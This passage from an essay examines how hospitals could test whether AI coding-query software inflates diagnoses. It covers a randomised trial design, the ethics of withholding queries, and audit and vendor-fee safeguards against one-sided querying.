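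In both groups, the software would generate and log every query. CDI staff would work as usual but wouldn't see the withheld queries, since they might otherwise send the same questions by hand. The comparison would then measure what the software adds to the staff's work. The analysis should include every randomised stay, whether or not the doctor answered. Researchers also have to settle eligibility before randomising. Li and colleagues' system randomised 4,536 patients, but the researchers had to exclude more than half afterwards because they didn't qualify.

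| What to compare between the groups | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Codes and payment per stay | How much the tool changes the claim |
| Expected deaths, calculated from the codes | How much the tool changes the mortality score |
| Diagnoses that meet fixed criteria, and cases that the chart fails to name | Whether the record is more accurate |
| Tests, treatments and deaths within 30 days | Whether the tool changes care |
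| Time spent on queries, and queries from CDI staff | What the tool costs or saves clinicians |

Expected deaths are the most useful outcome for correcting the score. Randomisation makes the two groups about equally ill on arrival. If the calculation uses only conditions present on admission, and expected deaths are 62.5 per 1,000 patients with queries and 50 per 1,000 without, the gap must come from documentation. The documentation effect is 62.5 ÷ 50 = 1.25. Multiplying the hospital's new ratio of 0.80 by 1.25 gives 1.00, which can be compared with its score from before the tool. The correction removes the effect of true additions as well as false ones, so it can help judge whether care has improved but doesn't show which ratio is fairer.

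A hospital could answer the coding questions fairly quickly. To detect a rise in coded respiratory failure from 20% to 30% of pneumonia patients, it would need about 300 patients in each group, or about seven months of admissions at a hospital with 1,000 pneumonia patients a year. Detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4.5% would take about 28,000 patients in each group, which only a large hospital system or a group of hospitals could manage.

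#### The ethics of silence

Some queries contain information that a doctor needs. Withholding the message could harm the pneumonia patient if their saturation was 88% and nobody had ordered oxygen. The risk is much lower if the patient is already on oxygen and only the name of the condition is in question. Before the trial, doctors with no stake in its result should list the findings that the software must always report, such as untreated abnormal results and signs of sepsis. An independent monitor should be able to see the withheld queries and stop the trial.

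The line between care and documentation isn't always clear. Li and colleagues' alerts included treatment advice as well as a possible diagnosis, and they changed what doctors did. Within three days, 5.0% of patients in the alert group had received anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys, compared with 11.0% in the other group. A message that only asked for a diagnosis might also have reminded some doctors to stop the painkillers.

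But showing every message isn't clearly safer. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. With alerts, doctors documented the injury 28% more often, and fewer patients' injuries got worse. Mortality didn't change significantly, and more patients had dialysis, which may have been necessary or excessive. A small German trial, *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*, likewise found more documentation (40% of patients against 25%) and no difference in kidney function. If alerts with medical advice have such mixed results, a hospital can reasonably withhold questions about wording while it studies their effects.

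The ethics committee for Li and colleagues' trial waived individual consent because the risk was minimal and contacting patients could have affected the results. A trial of billing-related queries might qualify for a waiver on the same grounds, although patients could reasonably want to know about it. If hospitals instead turn the tool on for everyone without a trial, they will never learn whether it puts false diagnoses in patients' records.

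If important findings are exempt, the trial provides no evidence about the queries most likely to help patients. The hospital may also lose money. If queries would have added respiratory failure to 10% of the 300 silent stays, at about $5,000 each, it would forgo about $150,000. It could recover some of this by saving a copy of the codes at discharge for the trial, then releasing the withheld queries before sending the bill. Doctors would then be answering from memory, so their answers would need particular care.

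### Who chooses, who audits and who gets paid

A trial tests a tool at one point in time, and the vendor may change the software a month later, so hospitals also need ongoing safeguards that make one-sided querying less likely.

A hospital could have one team choose the queries and another audit them, so that the people who set the tool's priorities don't evaluate their own work. The auditors would need the logs of what the software could have asked, along with randomly selected charts that produced no query, to achieve more than the audits in the professional guidelines. But both teams usually answer to the same executives, who are also responsible for the hospital's income. Small hospitals may not have enough staff for two teams, though neighbouring hospitals could audit each other.

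Another is to put equal effort into adding and removing diagnoses. This addresses the bias in selection, but "equal" is easy to define badly. In the earlier invented example, the charts had 300 omissions and 100 false entries, so a rule requiring equal numbers of queries would either leave some omissions unqueried or pester doctors about sound diagnoses. It makes more sense to search equally hard in both directions, for instance by reviewing the same number of random charts with and without a diagnosis, and let the findings determine the number of queries. The hospital would still be paying staff to find reasons to reduce its revenue, and that work is likely to be cut first when budgets are tight.

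Hospitals can also refuse to pay vendors a share of the revenue their tools add. Vendors openly advertise this revenue. *Policy brief*, a December 2025 paper on AI scribes and coding, quotes Ambience Healthcare's claim that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". A flat fee removes the vendor's direct reward for each extra code, and it is the easiest of the three changes to make because it takes only a contract. But a vendor on a flat fee still wants the hospital to renew, and will probably still advertise the extra revenue. A fee per query would be worse, since it rewards volume. Paying for accuracy in blinded audits would be better, as long as the audits also counted omissions and false entries the tool had ignored, so that the vendor couldn't score well by asking only easy questions.

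The contract affects only the vendor's incentive. The hospital still earns about $5,000 when the pneumonia patient's doctor chooses "acute hypoxic respiratory failure", so changing the fee without auditing how queries are selected would leave most of the problem in place.
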